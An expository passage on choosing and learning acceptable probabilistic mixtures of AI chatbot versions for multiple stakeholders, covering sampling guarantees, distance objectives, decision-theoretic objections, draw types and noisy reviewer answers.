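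Helly's theorem gives a faster method when few refusals are necessary. The developer finds a witness set and tries dropping each member in turn, because at least one of them will refuse any mixture. If the remaining stakeholders still conflict, the developer finds a new witness set among them and repeats the step. With five versions and at most three refusals, the last step has at most $5^3 = 125$ combinations to consider. In the chatbot example, dropping either the regulator or the hospital resolves the conflict at once.

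### Asking a random sample of stakeholders

These methods assume that the developer knows every stakeholder's boundary, and learning them all can take hundreds of thousands of questions. A developer that can tolerate some refusals can instead learn the boundaries of a random sample of stakeholders and choose the mixture that the fewest of them refuse. Teh and Goldberg prove that the accuracy of this method, measured as a fraction of all stakeholders, depends only on the sample size and the number of versions, so a developer with a million customers doesn't need to question more of them than a developer with a thousand.

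The guarantee is too conservative to help a typical developer. With five versions, the formula requires a sample of about 452,000 to be 95% sure that refusals exceed the unavoidable minimum by at most 10% of all stakeholders.

Results on simulated samples were far better than that. Teh and Goldberg generated populations of 500 stakeholders with three versions, in which 15% of stakeholders refused a reference mixture and the rest accepted it. In the "separated" setting, those who accepted it had a slack of at least 0.05, on a scale where each stakeholder's scores run from 0 to 1. In the "near-threshold" setting, their slack was less than 0.05. The table gives the average number of extra refusals as a percentage of all stakeholders.

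| Method | Sample | Separated | Near-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest refusals in the sample | 30 | 6.81% | 6.25% |
| Fewest refusals in the sample | 120 | 1.67% | 1.36% |
| Fewest refusals in the sample | 480 | 0.43% | 0.23% |
| Penalty below a slack of 0.02 | 120 | 1.96% | 3.60% |
| Penalty below a slack of 0.05 | 120 | 0.53% | 9.20% |

With a sample of 120 in the separated setting, there were about eight extra refusals on average (1.67% of the 500 stakeholders), on top of a minimum of 71 to 75. In the worst 5% of samples, there were at least 21 extra refusals. The experiment treated the sampled boundaries as known. Learning them to a precision of 0.01 would take up to 3,960 questions, compared with 16,500 for all 500 stakeholders.

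The last two rows show a method that remains fast with many versions. It adds a penalty for each sampled stakeholder whose slack is below a chosen level, proportional to the shortfall, instead of counting refusals. A linear program can minimise the total penalty. In the separated setting, a level of 0.05 led to fewer extra refusals than counting did. The counting method tends to choose mixtures exactly on some sampled stakeholders' boundaries, where similar stakeholders outside the sample may refuse, while the penalty method favours mixtures that leave some slack. In the near-threshold setting, no such slack was available for most stakeholders, and the same level produced the worst result in the table.

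The guarantee requires random selection. Suppose the developer always consults the same internal teams and large customers, and chooses its questions without randomness. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more versions, questioning $K$ of the $n$ stakeholders can then lead to $n-K$ more refusals than necessary, however many questions those $K$ answer.

In the proof, an opponent chooses the preferences of the $n-K$ stakeholders the developer hasn't asked, after the developer proposes a mixture. Everyone the developer has asked accepts exactly the mixtures of versions 1 and 2. If the developer proposes version 1 alone, the opponent decides that the remaining stakeholders accept only version 2. If the developer proposes anything else, the opponent decides that they accept only version 1. In both cases all $n-K$ of them refuse the proposal, although one of the two versions would have satisfied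 everyone.

The worst case of 400 extra refusals requires preferences arranged to defeat the developer, and real customers do not arrange theirs that way. When Teh and Goldberg picked 100 of the 500 simulated stakeholders at random, the average was about eight extra refusals. We can infer little about a fixed panel from this result, because large customers may differ from small ones in ways that no amount of questioning would reveal. Sampling also suits customers better than regulators. If a regulator's acceptance is mandatory, the developer should question the regulator directly instead of leaving its inclusion to chance.

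### Measuring how badly a mixture misses

Counting the stakeholders who reject a mixture ignores how far it is from what they would accept. If the developer deploys only the strict version of the chatbot, the hospital gets a 12% refusal rate, three percentage points above its limit. If the strict version handles 87.5% of conversations, the rate is 10.75%. Only the hospital rejects each mixture, so the count is the same, even though the second is closer to what the hospital wants.

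Each stakeholder scores mixtures on a private scale, so adding up how far the scores fall short of the bars is not a reliable way to compare mixtures. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg show the problem with two stakeholders and two versions. One stakeholder scores the versions 1 and 0 and has a bar of 0.5. The other scores them 1 and 0.5 and has a bar of 0.75. Both accept exactly the mixtures that give version 1 at least half of the requests. But if version 1 gets 30% of the requests, the first stakeholder's score falls short by 0.2 and the second's by 0.1.

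Their solution is to measure distances between mixtures. For a refused mixture $x$, they divide the shortfall by the spread of the stakeholder's scores:

$$v_i(x) = \frac{\tau_i - (u_{i1}x_1 + \dots + u_{im}x_m)}{\sqrt{(u_{i1}-\bar u_i)^2 + \dots + (u_{im}-\bar u_i)^2}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average of the stakeholder's scores for the $m$ versions. If the stakeholder accepts the mixture, $v_i(x)$ is zero. The result is the straight-line distance from the mixture to the flat surface that contains the stakeholder's boundary, and it stays the same if the stakeholder changes scale. Both stakeholders in the example are at a distance of 0.283.

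To combine the distances, Teh and Goldberg use the power mean

$$\left(\frac{v_1(x)^q + v_2(x)^q + \dots + v_n(x)^q}{n}\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$ this is the average distance. Larger values of $q$ give more weight to large violations, and as $q$ grows without limit, only the largest one counts. Once the boundaries are known, minimising this quantity is a convex problem that standard software can solve efficiently, even with many versions.

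In the chatbot example, the average distance is the same for every share of the strict version from 70% to 87.5%, because moving closer to a mixture the regulator accepts means moving equally far from one the hospital accepts. For any larger $q$, the best share is halfway, at 78.75%. The mixture then gives 0.37% harmful replies and 9.875% refusals, so both the regulator and the hospital reject it. The developer could have satisfied either one, but choosing the halfway share makes the larger of the two violations smaller and leads one more stakeholder to reject the mixture.

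The distance measures only changes in traffic, so at the halfway point, moving 8.75% of conversations counts as equally serious for both parties, whatever the harm involved. The distance also depends on which versions are on the menu. Suppose two stakeholders score three versions 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0. The spread in the formula is 0.816 for both. If the developer adds an exact copy of version 3, the spreads become 0.866 and 1, so the same shortfall now counts for less with the second stakeholder than with the first. Adding a copy can therefore change which mixture comes out best, even though it offers no new behaviour.

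### Distances that no answers can reveal

For some stakeholders, the answers do not determine the distance at all. Suppose a safety team has a bar of 1 and scores the three versions either 1, 0 and 0.5 or 1, 0.5 and 0. In both cases, it accepts version 1 on its own and refuses any mixture that sends traffic to version 2 or version 3, so the developer cannot tell from its answers which of those two versions it considers worse.

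This happens when every version a stakeholder accepts scores exactly at the bar and the stakeholder rejects at least two others. Teh and Goldberg suggest planning for the largest distance that fits the answers, which is the distance to the nearest mixture the stakeholder accepts. If a share $\beta$ of all stakeholders are of this kind, the resulting power mean is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\beta^{1/q}$ above the best possible. They also prove that no method based on accept/reject answers can remove the dependence on $\beta$, even with unlimited questions. When a tenth of the stakeholders are of this kind and $q = 1$, the upper limit is 0.14, but no method can guarantee a loss below about 0.006.

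These stakeholders have zero tolerance for certain versions, as a safety reviewer easily could. The distance is therefore least informative about the people whose objections a developer might most want to rank by severity.

### Many stakeholders or accurate boundaries

Random sampling works for distances as well, and again the accuracy does not depend on the number of stakeholders. A developer with a limited number of questions must choose between asking more stakeholders and learning each boundary more accurately. Teh and Goldberg tested this with 1,000 simulated stakeholders, ten versions and 3,200 questions in total. They stopped each bisection early and used the midpoint of the remaining interval when a stakeholder's share was below the 109 questions that LearnHyperplane needs.

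They compared a population with broadly similar preferences to one with five groups that favoured different versions, the smallest of which was the strictest. The table shows how far the chosen mixture's power mean, with $q = 2$, was from the best possible one, averaged over 100 populations.

| Stakeholders sampled | Questions available for each | Similar preferences | Conflicting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
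| 5 | 640 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 160 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 160 | 20 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 320 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.037 |

In both populations, average loss was lowest when 80 stakeholders answered 40 questions each. In the population with conflicting groups, errors in the estimated boundaries contributed almost nothing to the loss at that setting. With 320 stakeholders, each answered only the ten questions about single versions, so the boundaries had to be guessed, and errors in those guesses accounted for about 96% of the loss.

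The best split depends on the population. When preferences were similar, 160 or 320 stakeholders did about as well as 80. In the conflicting groups, 320 also did about as well as 80 once Teh and Goldberg moved the bars closer to the middle of each stakeholder's range, where the crude guesses happened to be less biased. In every variant they tried, though, learning a few boundaries exactly was a poor use of the questions, because a search for the smallest average distance can tolerate small errors that a search for unanimity cannot.

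A separate simulation, with 300 stakeholders in groups of 180, 75 and 45 and six versions, shows how the choice of $q$ can affect violations. Switching from the average distance to the largest distance reduced the largest violation from 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average violation from 0.047 to 0.066. The smallest group gained most, and some of the burden shifted to the group of 75. Teh and Goldberg chose the population parameters to make such effects visible, so the results show that the trade-off exists but don't indicate how large it would be for a real developer.

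### Choosing between the two objectives

The number of stakeholders who refuse is the better measure when a small violation has the same consequences as a large one. If a hospital cannot buy a chatbot that exceeds its limit, a refusal rate of 9.1% loses the sale just as 12% does. A low average distance can then mislead, because hundreds of customers might still narrowly refuse the mixture. Distance is more useful when stakeholders will tolerate a small violation but not a large one, as they might while waiting for a new version.

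Both objectives are also suitable only if the developer may go ahead despite a refusal, so neither works for a stakeholder whose acceptance is mandatory. Counting would treat a regulator as one vote among many, and the power mean would let a gain for customers offset a breach of the regulator's cap. Teh and Goldberg warn against using their distance objective this way. They recommend keeping safety requirements that must hold without exception as constraints on the mixtures the developer considers.

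In the chatbot example, this means restricting the search to mixtures with at least 87.5% strict traffic. The hospital rejects all of these, so counting rejections cannot distinguish between them. The distance objective selects 87.5%, which keeps the hospital's refusal rate at 10.75% instead of 12%. If the hospital's limit were mandatory too, no mixture would meet both limits, and the developer would have to change the menu or persuade one of the two stakeholders to relax its limit.

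Other approaches start from richer information about preferences. Policy aggregation applies voting rules to the whole range of policies a system could follow, using each person's ranking or scores. Another approach looks for a lottery in the ex-ante core, which roughly means that no group making up a tenth of the stakeholders could take a tenth of the probability and use it in a way that all its members would prefer, judged before the random draw. Accept/reject answers supply only part of the information these methods need. A fully learned boundary between accepted and rejected mixtures usually shows how a stakeholder ranks mixtures, if they care about more than whether a mixture meets their threshold. But testing for the core also requires comparing a share of the probability with having none. That comparison needs a zero point on each stakeholder's scale, which accept/reject answers do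 not reveal.

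## Stakeholders who do not judge a mixture by its average

The average-score rule holds exactly for any single limit on an average rate, whatever the stakeholder's attitude to risk. For a stakeholder who goes by judgement, the rule is an assumption about preferences, and it depends mainly on the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Under this axiom, someone who prefers mixture $x$ to mixture $y$ also prefers a blend of $x$ with any third mixture to a blend of $y$ with that mixture in the same proportions. Someone who is indifferent between $x$ and $y$ is also indifferent between the two blends.

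Independence makes boundaries straight. Suppose a stakeholder considers $x$ and $y$ equally good. Blending each with $y$ in the same proportion must leave them equally good, and blending $y$ with $y$ just gives $y$, so any blend of $x$ and $y$ is as good as $y$. If two mixtures are exactly at the bar, every blend of them is therefore at the bar too, as on a line or a flat plane.

Teh and Goldberg point out that their results use expected utility theory only to ensure that the boundary between the mixtures a stakeholder accepts and those they refuse is flat. A stakeholder may violate the theory in other ways as long as this boundary is flat. It may not be flat if the stakeholder cares about variance, gives small probabilities extra weight, or distrusts the stated probabilities.

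### Objections from decision theory

In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. The first is between a certain \$1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. These people take the certain \$1 million in the first case and the chance of \$5 million in the second, even though the cases differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which brings \$1 million in the first case and nothing in the second. A reviewer who would give up more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10% shows a similar pattern.

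The Allais pattern does not prove that an acceptance boundary bends. Straight lines of equally good mixtures would also produce it if their slopes differed, and the developer needs only one of those lines. Attitudes to mixing itself threaten the straight boundary more directly. In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody examines Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, in which a cautious person discounts the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose one gamble pays 4 with probability 25% and 2 otherwise, and another pays 3 with probability 75% and 1 otherwise. If the person squares the probabilities of improvement, each gamble is worth 2.125, but a coin flip between them is worth only 2.03125.

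If two versions had these payoffs for a stakeholder with a bar of 2.1, the stakeholder would accept either version alone but refuse an even mixture. Under the same formula, a mixture that gives the first version a share $p$ is worth $2.125 - 0.375p(1-p)$, so the stakeholder accepts it only if $p$ is below about 7% or above about 93%.

In many experiments, people show the opposite preference. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, let people choose from continuous ranges of lotteries, and many preferred mixtures in ways that expected utility theory rules out. In the *Ranges of Randomization* experiment, most subjects chose to randomise in most questions. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, survey similar findings for gambles, games, and choices that affect other people.

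Researchers disagree about why people choose mixtures. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, link the behaviour to conflicts between salient features, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and find that task difficulty does not explain it. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested three explanations against each other and attributed most mixing to random variation in choices and only a small part to a real taste for mixtures. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomise even when one option is plainly better, which most preference-based theories cannot explain. These experiments give good reason to doubt that human judgement produces flat boundaries. But their subjects were choosing among gambles, not approving a product, so the results don't show how far, or in which direction, a reviewer's boundary would bend.

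Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967, based on fairness. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates it with two people who need one kidney, where each gets a utility of 1 from receiving it and 0 otherwise. Giving it to either person produces a total of 1, and so does a coin flip, which gives each an expected 0.5. A planner who judges by averages is therefore indifferent among all three, while Diamond considered the coin flip better because it gives both people a chance. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak versions of this concern conflict with the independence axiom.

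The concern seems to be common. Barton, Bernheim and Naecker describe a prize draw with twenty tickets, in which one household already holds ten that it did not earn. Most people strictly prefer to give all ten remaining tickets to the other household. A regulator could reason the same way about two versions that each serve a different group of users well, and reject each version alone but accept an even split.

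### A veto on one version

A safety team may refuse any mixture that ever uses a particular version. This veto still fits the average-score rule if the team scores that version 0, scores all the others 1, and sets its bar at 1. With three versions and a veto on version 3, the acceptance region is the side of the triangle between versions 1 and 2. Mathematicians call the corners, sides and flat surfaces of a simplex its faces. Teh and Goldberg prove that if a stakeholder follows the average-score rule and has an acceptance region with no volume, that region is a face.

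A cutting-plane method can't find a region like this. Each proposal is the centre of a region with positive area, so it gives every version a positive share and the team refuses it, however good the cuts are. The volume test eventually indicates that no region of the chosen size is acceptable, although a whole side of the triangle is.

LearnHyperplane handles the veto correctly because it searches along the edges, where it can reach a face. At a precision of 0.01, the team refuses shares for version 1 of 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on up to 99.997% on the edge between versions 3 and 1. After these 15 refusals, the only possible turning point on the grid is 100%. Once the developer knows about the veto, it can remove version 3 from the menu. The other stakeholders then have to agree on a mixture of versions 1 and 2, and the mixtures they all accept may fill an interval that a volume-based search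 can find.

The procedure fails if the same team also wants version 1 to handle at least 60% of requests. Each condition fits the average-score rule, but the two together do not. If the procedure uses version 3 as its reference, its result is that the team accepts only pure version 1. If it uses version 2, it finds a turning point of 0.6 on one edge and 1 on the other, and its formula for the last coefficient divides by zero. Division by zero cannot happen under the average-score rule, so the developer would at least notice the problem when version 2 is the reference.

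### A limit on variance

Suppose one version always costs 0 per request and the other always costs 1, and a finance team wants predictable costs. If the second version gets a share $p$, the average cost is $p$ and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

With a cap of 0.1 on the variance, the team accepts shares of at most 11.3% or at least 88.7%. Its acceptance region consists of two separate pieces, so it is not convex. An even split has a variance of 0.25, two and a half times the cap.

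Each version alone has a variance of zero, so the team accepts both. LearnHyperplane therefore stops after two questions and returns the answer that the team accepts every mixture, when the team actually rejects 77% of them.

The error can also persist after a direct refusal. Suppose another stakeholder requires at least 50% for the second version. The deterministic search by Choo and colleagues eventually proposes an even split, which the finance team refuses. The search then runs LearnHyperplane on the finance team and records that it accepts everything. When the search proposes the even split again, it no longer asks the finance team, so it outputs the mixture the team has just refused. A developer can prevent this by checking every learned boundary against the answers already received.

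The result also depends on which variance the team caps. If the cap applies to the average cost of $N$ independently routed requests, the variance is $p(1-p)/N$, which is at most $0.25/N$, so the team accepts every mixture when $N$ is three or more. A finance team that looks at monthly bills would have little reason to object to mixing, but one that needs each request to have a predictable cost would have reason to object.

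### Two requirements behind one answer

A stakeholder who wants each of two versions to handle at least 40% of requests accepts only mixtures in which each version's share is between 40% and 60%. This region is convex, but it contains neither version alone. LearnHyperplane therefore receives two rejections and returns that the stakeholder rejects every mixture. The search then stops, and the developer wrongly concludes that no acceptable mixture exists.

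This can happen even when a stakeholder has ordinary preferences. Suppose one customer applies both limits from the chatbot example, 0.5% for harmful replies and 9% for refusals. The customer rejects each version alone but accepts any mixture with 62.5% to 70% strict traffic. The rule is exact for either limit by itself, since both concern average rates, but the procedure fails because one accept/reject answer combines them. Large customers and regulators often have several requirements, so this may be the most common way real reviews violate the model.

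The remedy is for the developer to ask the customer for a separate answer on each requirement and treat each requirement as its own stakeholder. If the customer gives only a combined answer, the developer has to find an accepted mixture before it can search for the boundaries. With two versions and an acceptable range 7.5 percentage points wide, trying shares of 7.5%, 15%, 22.5% and so on will find an accepted mixture in at most 13 proposals. With more versions, the number of proposals can grow exponentially, as it does when a committee gives only joint verdicts.

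### One draw or many

A mixture with two thirds strict traffic can be deployed in three ways. The developer can draw a version for each request, once for each user, or once for everybody. The average rates are the same in all three.

Suppose 600 users each send 50 risky prompts, 30,000 in total, and each prompt independently has a 0.2% chance of a harmful reply from the strict version or a 1% chance from the lenient version.

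| | Draw for each request | Draw for each user | Single draw for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, on average | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 12 | 13 | 114 |
| Users who get at least one, on average | 125 | 117 | 57 or 237 |
| A user's chance of getting at least one | 20.9% | 9.5% or 39.5% | 9.5% or 39.5% |

With a draw for each request, all users face the same risk. With a draw for each user, slightly fewer people get a harmful reply, but the 200 or so users on the lenient version face four times the risk of the others. With a single draw, there is a one-in-three chance that everyone gets the lenient version, which makes the total about 300 instead of 60.

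Drawing a version at random for each request also exposes nearly every user to every version. After ten requests, a user has a $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98%, chance of having been given the lenient version. If some harmful prompt always works on that version, an attacker who can repeat it ten times will almost certainly succeed. Assigning each user to a single version once would stop about two thirds of attackers, unless they can open new accounts.

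Assignment by user can put the hospital over its refusal limit. If the hospital has 20 users who send equal numbers of requests, its limit allows at most 14 of them to get the strict version. When each user has a two-thirds chance of getting that version, more than 14 get it about 30% of the time, even though the expected refusal rate of 8.7% is within the limit. If the developer assigns the whole hospital as one account, its refusal rate will be either 12%, which is over the limit, or 2%.

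With a single draw, the mixture no longer solves the original problem, because either the hospital or the safety team would have rejected whichever version the draw selects. Mongin and Pivato (2018) call judgements made before uncertainty is resolved *ex ante* and judgements made afterwards *ex post*. The safety team can accept the mixture ex ante, because the expected rate is 0.47%, and still object ex post if the draw selects a version with a rate of 1%.

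A stakeholder may insist that whichever version is drawn be acceptable to it. It then accepts a mixture only if it would accept each version in it by itself, so its acceptance region is a face, as with a veto. If every stakeholder insists on this, mixing never helps, because any version in a mixture they all accept would be acceptable to everyone by itself.

Fairness can lead to the same conflict between the two judgements. Someone who prefers a coin flip to either outcome may want to flip again after it lands. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate over such inconsistency has mostly concerned attitudes to risk, but that similar considerations apply to fairness. Fairness can also depend on more than each person's chances. The Big Questions' *What's Fair is Fair* (2015) compares ways to allocate places at a good school. In one, a coin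 decides between two randomly formed groups, and in another it decides between white and black students. Every student has a 50% chance in both cases, so anyone who prefers the first method must care about something else. A developer that flipped one coin to decide which of two countries gets the strict version would face the same objection.

### Rare catastrophes and shared flaws

The type of draw matters most when a single event could outweigh everything else. Suppose the lenient version causes a catastrophe once in a million requests on average, the strict version never does, and the deployment will handle three million requests. If the lenient version has a one-third share, the expected number of catastrophes is 1 under any type of draw. If the developer draws for each request, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, because about a million requests go to the lenient version. With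 a single draw, the chance is 32%, because there is a two-thirds chance that the lenient version is never used.

A stakeholder who caps the chance of a catastrophe at 20% would allow the lenient version at most 7.4% of traffic if the developer draws a version for each request, or a 21% probability if the developer draws once. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the average rate per request when the developer draws for each request, and is a weighted average of the versions' chances when there is a single draw. The average-score rule therefore holds in both cases, and the acceptance regions have flat boundaries even with more versions, but the boundaries differ. If the developer's question doesn't specify the type of draw, the developer could learn the wrong boundary.

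Harms that occur together are harder to represent. Suppose each of three versions independently has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would make all its traffic unsafe. The expected share of unsafe traffic is 1% for every mixture, so a stakeholder who judged by that average would not prefer any of them. But compared with using one version for everything, splitting the traffic evenly by request lowers the chance that all of it is unsafe from 1% to one in a million, and raises the chance that at least some is unsafe from 1% to about 3%. A stakeholder who fears a total failure would want to spread the traffic, while one who fears any incident would want to concentrate it.

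The first of these stakeholders might require that no version handle more than half of the requests. Each version alone breaks this rule, so LearnHyperplane would again report that the stakeholder rejects everything, although a quarter of the triangle is acceptable. The stakeholder would also have to know that the developer draws a version separately for each request. Doody notes that an investment portfolio contains part of every investment, while a lottery gives a chance of getting all of one. Drawing separately for each request divides a large deployment among the versions, as a portfolio would, whereas a single draw would send every request to the same version.

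### Which guarantees survive curved boundaries

Some results need only convex acceptance regions. The table shows which ones still hold if the boundaries may be curved or have corners.

| Result under the average-score rule | Does it hold for any convex region? |
|---|---|
| A stakeholder who accepts every version alone accepts every mixture | Yes |
| A stakeholder who rejects every version alone rejects every mixture | No, as the 40% example shows |
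| LearnHyperplane finds the exact boundary | No |
| Volume limits the number of refusals in a cutting-plane search | Yes, if every refusal comes with a cut |
| At most $m$ stakeholders are enough to show that no acceptable mixture exists | Yes, because Helly's theorem covers all convex sets |
| A random sample's accuracy does not depend on the number of stakeholders | Only if the regions are simple enough |
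| Questioning a fixed panel guarantees nothing for everyone else | Yes |

For the random sample, Teh and Goldberg need a limit on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of acceptance and refusal the mixtures can produce among stakeholders. If another model of acceptance has VC dimension $d$, their guarantee for the number of refusals holds with $d$ in place of $m$. Their linear program and their exact method for small menus rely on the average-score rule, so they do not automatically carry over. The lower bounds on the number of questions carry over because a method that works for all convex regions must also work for those with flat boundaries.

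Lee and colleagues' general method can still obtain approximate cuts, but asking about each version alone may no longer provide the starting point it needs. A stakeholder with a curved boundary can also refuse again after giving a cut, so the limit of one refusal per stakeholder no longer holds.

With three versions, LearnHyperplane may exclude acceptable mixtures but won't include unacceptable ones, provided that the stakeholder's true region is convex, the stakeholder accepts some version alone, and the turning points are exact. Suppose the customer with two limits can also choose a balanced version, with 0.4% harmful replies and 8% refusals, which it accepts alone. The procedure finds that a mixture of the strict and balanced versions needs at least 75% balanced traffic, and a mixture of the lenient and balanced versions at least 83.3%. The learned region covers 4.2% of the triangle, while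 the true region covers 25.4%. Every mixture in the learned region is acceptable because it blends mixtures that the customer accepts. But if another stakeholder accepted at most 50% balanced traffic, the developer would wrongly conclude that the two conflict, although two thirds strict and one third lenient traffic would satisfy both.

This protection can fail with four versions. If a stakeholder accepts two and rejects two, four edges join an accepted version to a rejected one, but the procedure searches only three of them and infers the turning point on the fourth. If the boundary is curved, the inferred point can be wrong in either direction, so the learned region may include mixtures that the stakeholder rejects.

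A developer who is unsure about the average-score rule can ask all $n$ stakeholders about the final mixture before deploying it, which adds only one question per stakeholder. If all of them accept, the mixture is acceptable whatever the shape of their acceptance regions. No similar check exists for the conclusion that there is no acceptable mixture. As Teh and Goldberg observe, if acceptance regions can have any shape, the developer can infer nothing from a finite number of answers about mixtures that have not been proposed.

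## Wrong answers and revised bars

The search methods assume that every answer is correct and that no stakeholder changes its bar before the search ends. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that real judgements may be noisy or depend on context, and leave such answers to future work. Even when everyone answers honestly, four different things can go wrong:

- A reviewer makes a random slip, such as pressing the wrong button, and would probably answer correctly if asked again.
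- A reviewer makes the same error every time, for example because its test set lacks a common kind of harmful prompt.
- A mixture scores so close to the bar that the reviewer can't tell which side it is on.
- A reviewer changes its bar, so that last month's correct answer is wrong today.

### How one wrong answer spoils a search

Bisection discards half of the remaining interval after each answer and never goes back to it. In the three-version example, stakeholder 2's turning point between versions 1 and 2 is a 62.5% share for version 2. Suppose stakeholder 2 wrongly accepts the first mixture, an even split. The search then tests only smaller shares. Stakeholder 2 correctly refuses 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, and after eight questions the interval runs from 49.6% to 50%. The only fraction in it with a denominator of at most 10 is 1/2, so the developer records a turning point of 50% and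 has no reason to suspect a mistake.

This and the correct turning point of 40% between versions 3 and 2 give the condition $2x_2 + 0.33x_3 \ge 1$ instead of $1.6x_2 + 0.6x_3 \ge 1$. The deterministic search again takes 43 questions but now ends with the mixture (0.396, 0.479, 0.125). Stakeholder 2 scores this mixture at 0.621, below the bar of 0.7.

In the pseudocode by Choo and colleagues, the loop that checks each proposal skips every stakeholder whose boundary is already known, so the search outputs this mixture without asking stakeholder 2 about it.

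The randomised method puts every proposal to every stakeholder, so it would detect the refusal and double stakeholder 2's slips. But its pseudocode marks each learned boundary as known and never relearns it, so drawing stakeholder 2 more often only brings back the same wrong condition. In this example, stakeholder 2 refuses every mixture that the recorded conditions can lead to, so the method would keep making proposals forever. To fix this, both methods should put each final proposal to every stakeholder and, if a refusal contradicts a recorded boundary, discard that boundary and relearn it, which takes 19 questions here.

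A wrong refusal can do more damage than a wrong acceptance. If stakeholder 2 mistakenly refuses version 2 on its own, LearnHyperplane receives three refusals and returns the result that this stakeholder accepts nothing. The search then ends after five questions, reporting that no acceptable mixture exists. The developer has no mixture to propose to the stakeholders, so nothing prompts anyone to correct the error.

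The developer can catch a random slip in a bisection by asking again about both ends of the final interval. If exactly one answer is wrong, all the later answers move the search back towards the point it was about, so that point always becomes one of the ends. In the example, stakeholder 2 would probably refuse the even split the second time. The run includes four bisections, so this check adds only eight questions.

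### The cost of repeating every question

A more thorough remedy is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer. Teh and Goldberg analyse the case in which each answer is wrong with probability $p$, less than one half, independently of all the others, including repeats of the same question. If the error-free search takes at most $Q$ questions, the developer asks each one

$$r = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(Q/\delta)}{(1-2p)^2} \right\rceil$$

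times. All the majority answers are then correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. The developer also has to stop after $Q$ majority answers, because a wrong one could otherwise prolong the search.

With an error rate of 10%, asking 43 questions once each has only about a 1% chance of producing no wrong answers. For 95% confidence, the formula requires asking each question 22 times, or 946 questions in all.

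The formula gives more repetitions than necessary. A majority of nine answers is wrong only if at least five of them are wrong, which happens with probability 0.09%. Over 43 questions, the chance of any wrong majority is at most 3.8%, so nine repetitions per question are enough, and the total falls to 387. If the developer also stops repeating a question once five answers agree, the average is about 5.6 repetitions per question, or 240 in all.

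The number of repetitions grows slowly with the length of the search. The formula gives 22 for the 43-question run and 52 for a search of 650,000 questions, the baseline for five versions and 10,000 stakeholders. The error rate matters much more. In the 43-question run, an error rate of 30% requires 85 repetitions, and one of 40% requires 338.

### Errors that recur

Majority voting works only if a reviewer who answers a question wrongly may answer it correctly when asked again. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 10% of the questions and gives the same wrong answer every time. Asking each of the 43 questions 22 times produces 946 answers, but on average about four of the 43 results are still wrong, the same as without repetition. Teh and Goldberg say that persistent errors require a different model.

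People are likely to repeat their errors because they remember what they said. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied people who graded language model outputs to build automatic checks. Some said they had given an output a bad grade to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though they did not think it was bad. A safety team that has put a refusal in writing has an even stronger reason to stand by it.

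The developer can learn more by asking about a slightly different mixture. If stakeholder 2 accepts the even split but then refuses a mixture with 52% for version 2, one of the two answers must be wrong, because more of version 2 can only raise the score on that edge.

No such contradiction appears when the reviewer has measured a version wrongly. Suppose the safety team measures the lenient chatbot's rate of harmful replies as 0.8%, when the true rate is 1%. The team still follows the average-score rule exactly, but with the wrong score for that version. The developer finds a turning point of 50% strict traffic instead of 62.5%, and the team confirms it every time the developer asks. An even split actually gives 0.6% harmful replies, above the team's limit of 0.5%, but only new test data would reveal this.

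### Uncertainty near the bar

Bisection moves towards the mixtures that are hardest to judge. Suppose stakeholder 2 perceives each score with a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the search between versions 3 and 2, the first question compares a score of 0.75 with the bar of 0.7, and a wrong answer is almost impossible. The error rate is 11% by the third question, where the score is 0.6875, and 47% by the seventh, where it is 0.6992. Teh and Goldberg's formula would require about 3,500 repetitions of the seventh question.

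These errors do less harm, because a wrong answer near the turning point moves the result only slightly. They are also easier to detect. If stakeholder 2 wrongly accepts at the seventh question, the final interval runs from 39.06% to 39.84%. No fraction with a denominator of at most 10 lies in that range, so the developer learns that something is wrong. The early mistake at 50% went unnoticed because 1/2 was a valid candidate.

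Teh and Goldberg note that, without further assumptions, exact recovery is impossible when errors cluster near the boundary. A developer can instead stop each search when the answers become unreliable and keep both ends of the interval. With two or three versions, the accepted ends define an acceptance region slightly smaller than the true one, and the refused ends define one slightly larger. If the smaller regions have a mixture in common, everyone should accept it. If even the larger regions have none in common, the stakeholders really do conflict. Otherwise, the developer has to leave the question open, which is a weaker result than the exact methods promise but a more realistic one for human reviewers.

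### How consistently people judge

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. They asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. To keep participants from recognising repeated cases, they swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on controversial cases. In the larger of the paper's two studies, which had 82 participants, they did so about 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial cases.

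Participants in that study also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they changed their choice in fewer than 2% of trials. Asking people to confirm an answer therefore catches few of the answers they would change on another day.

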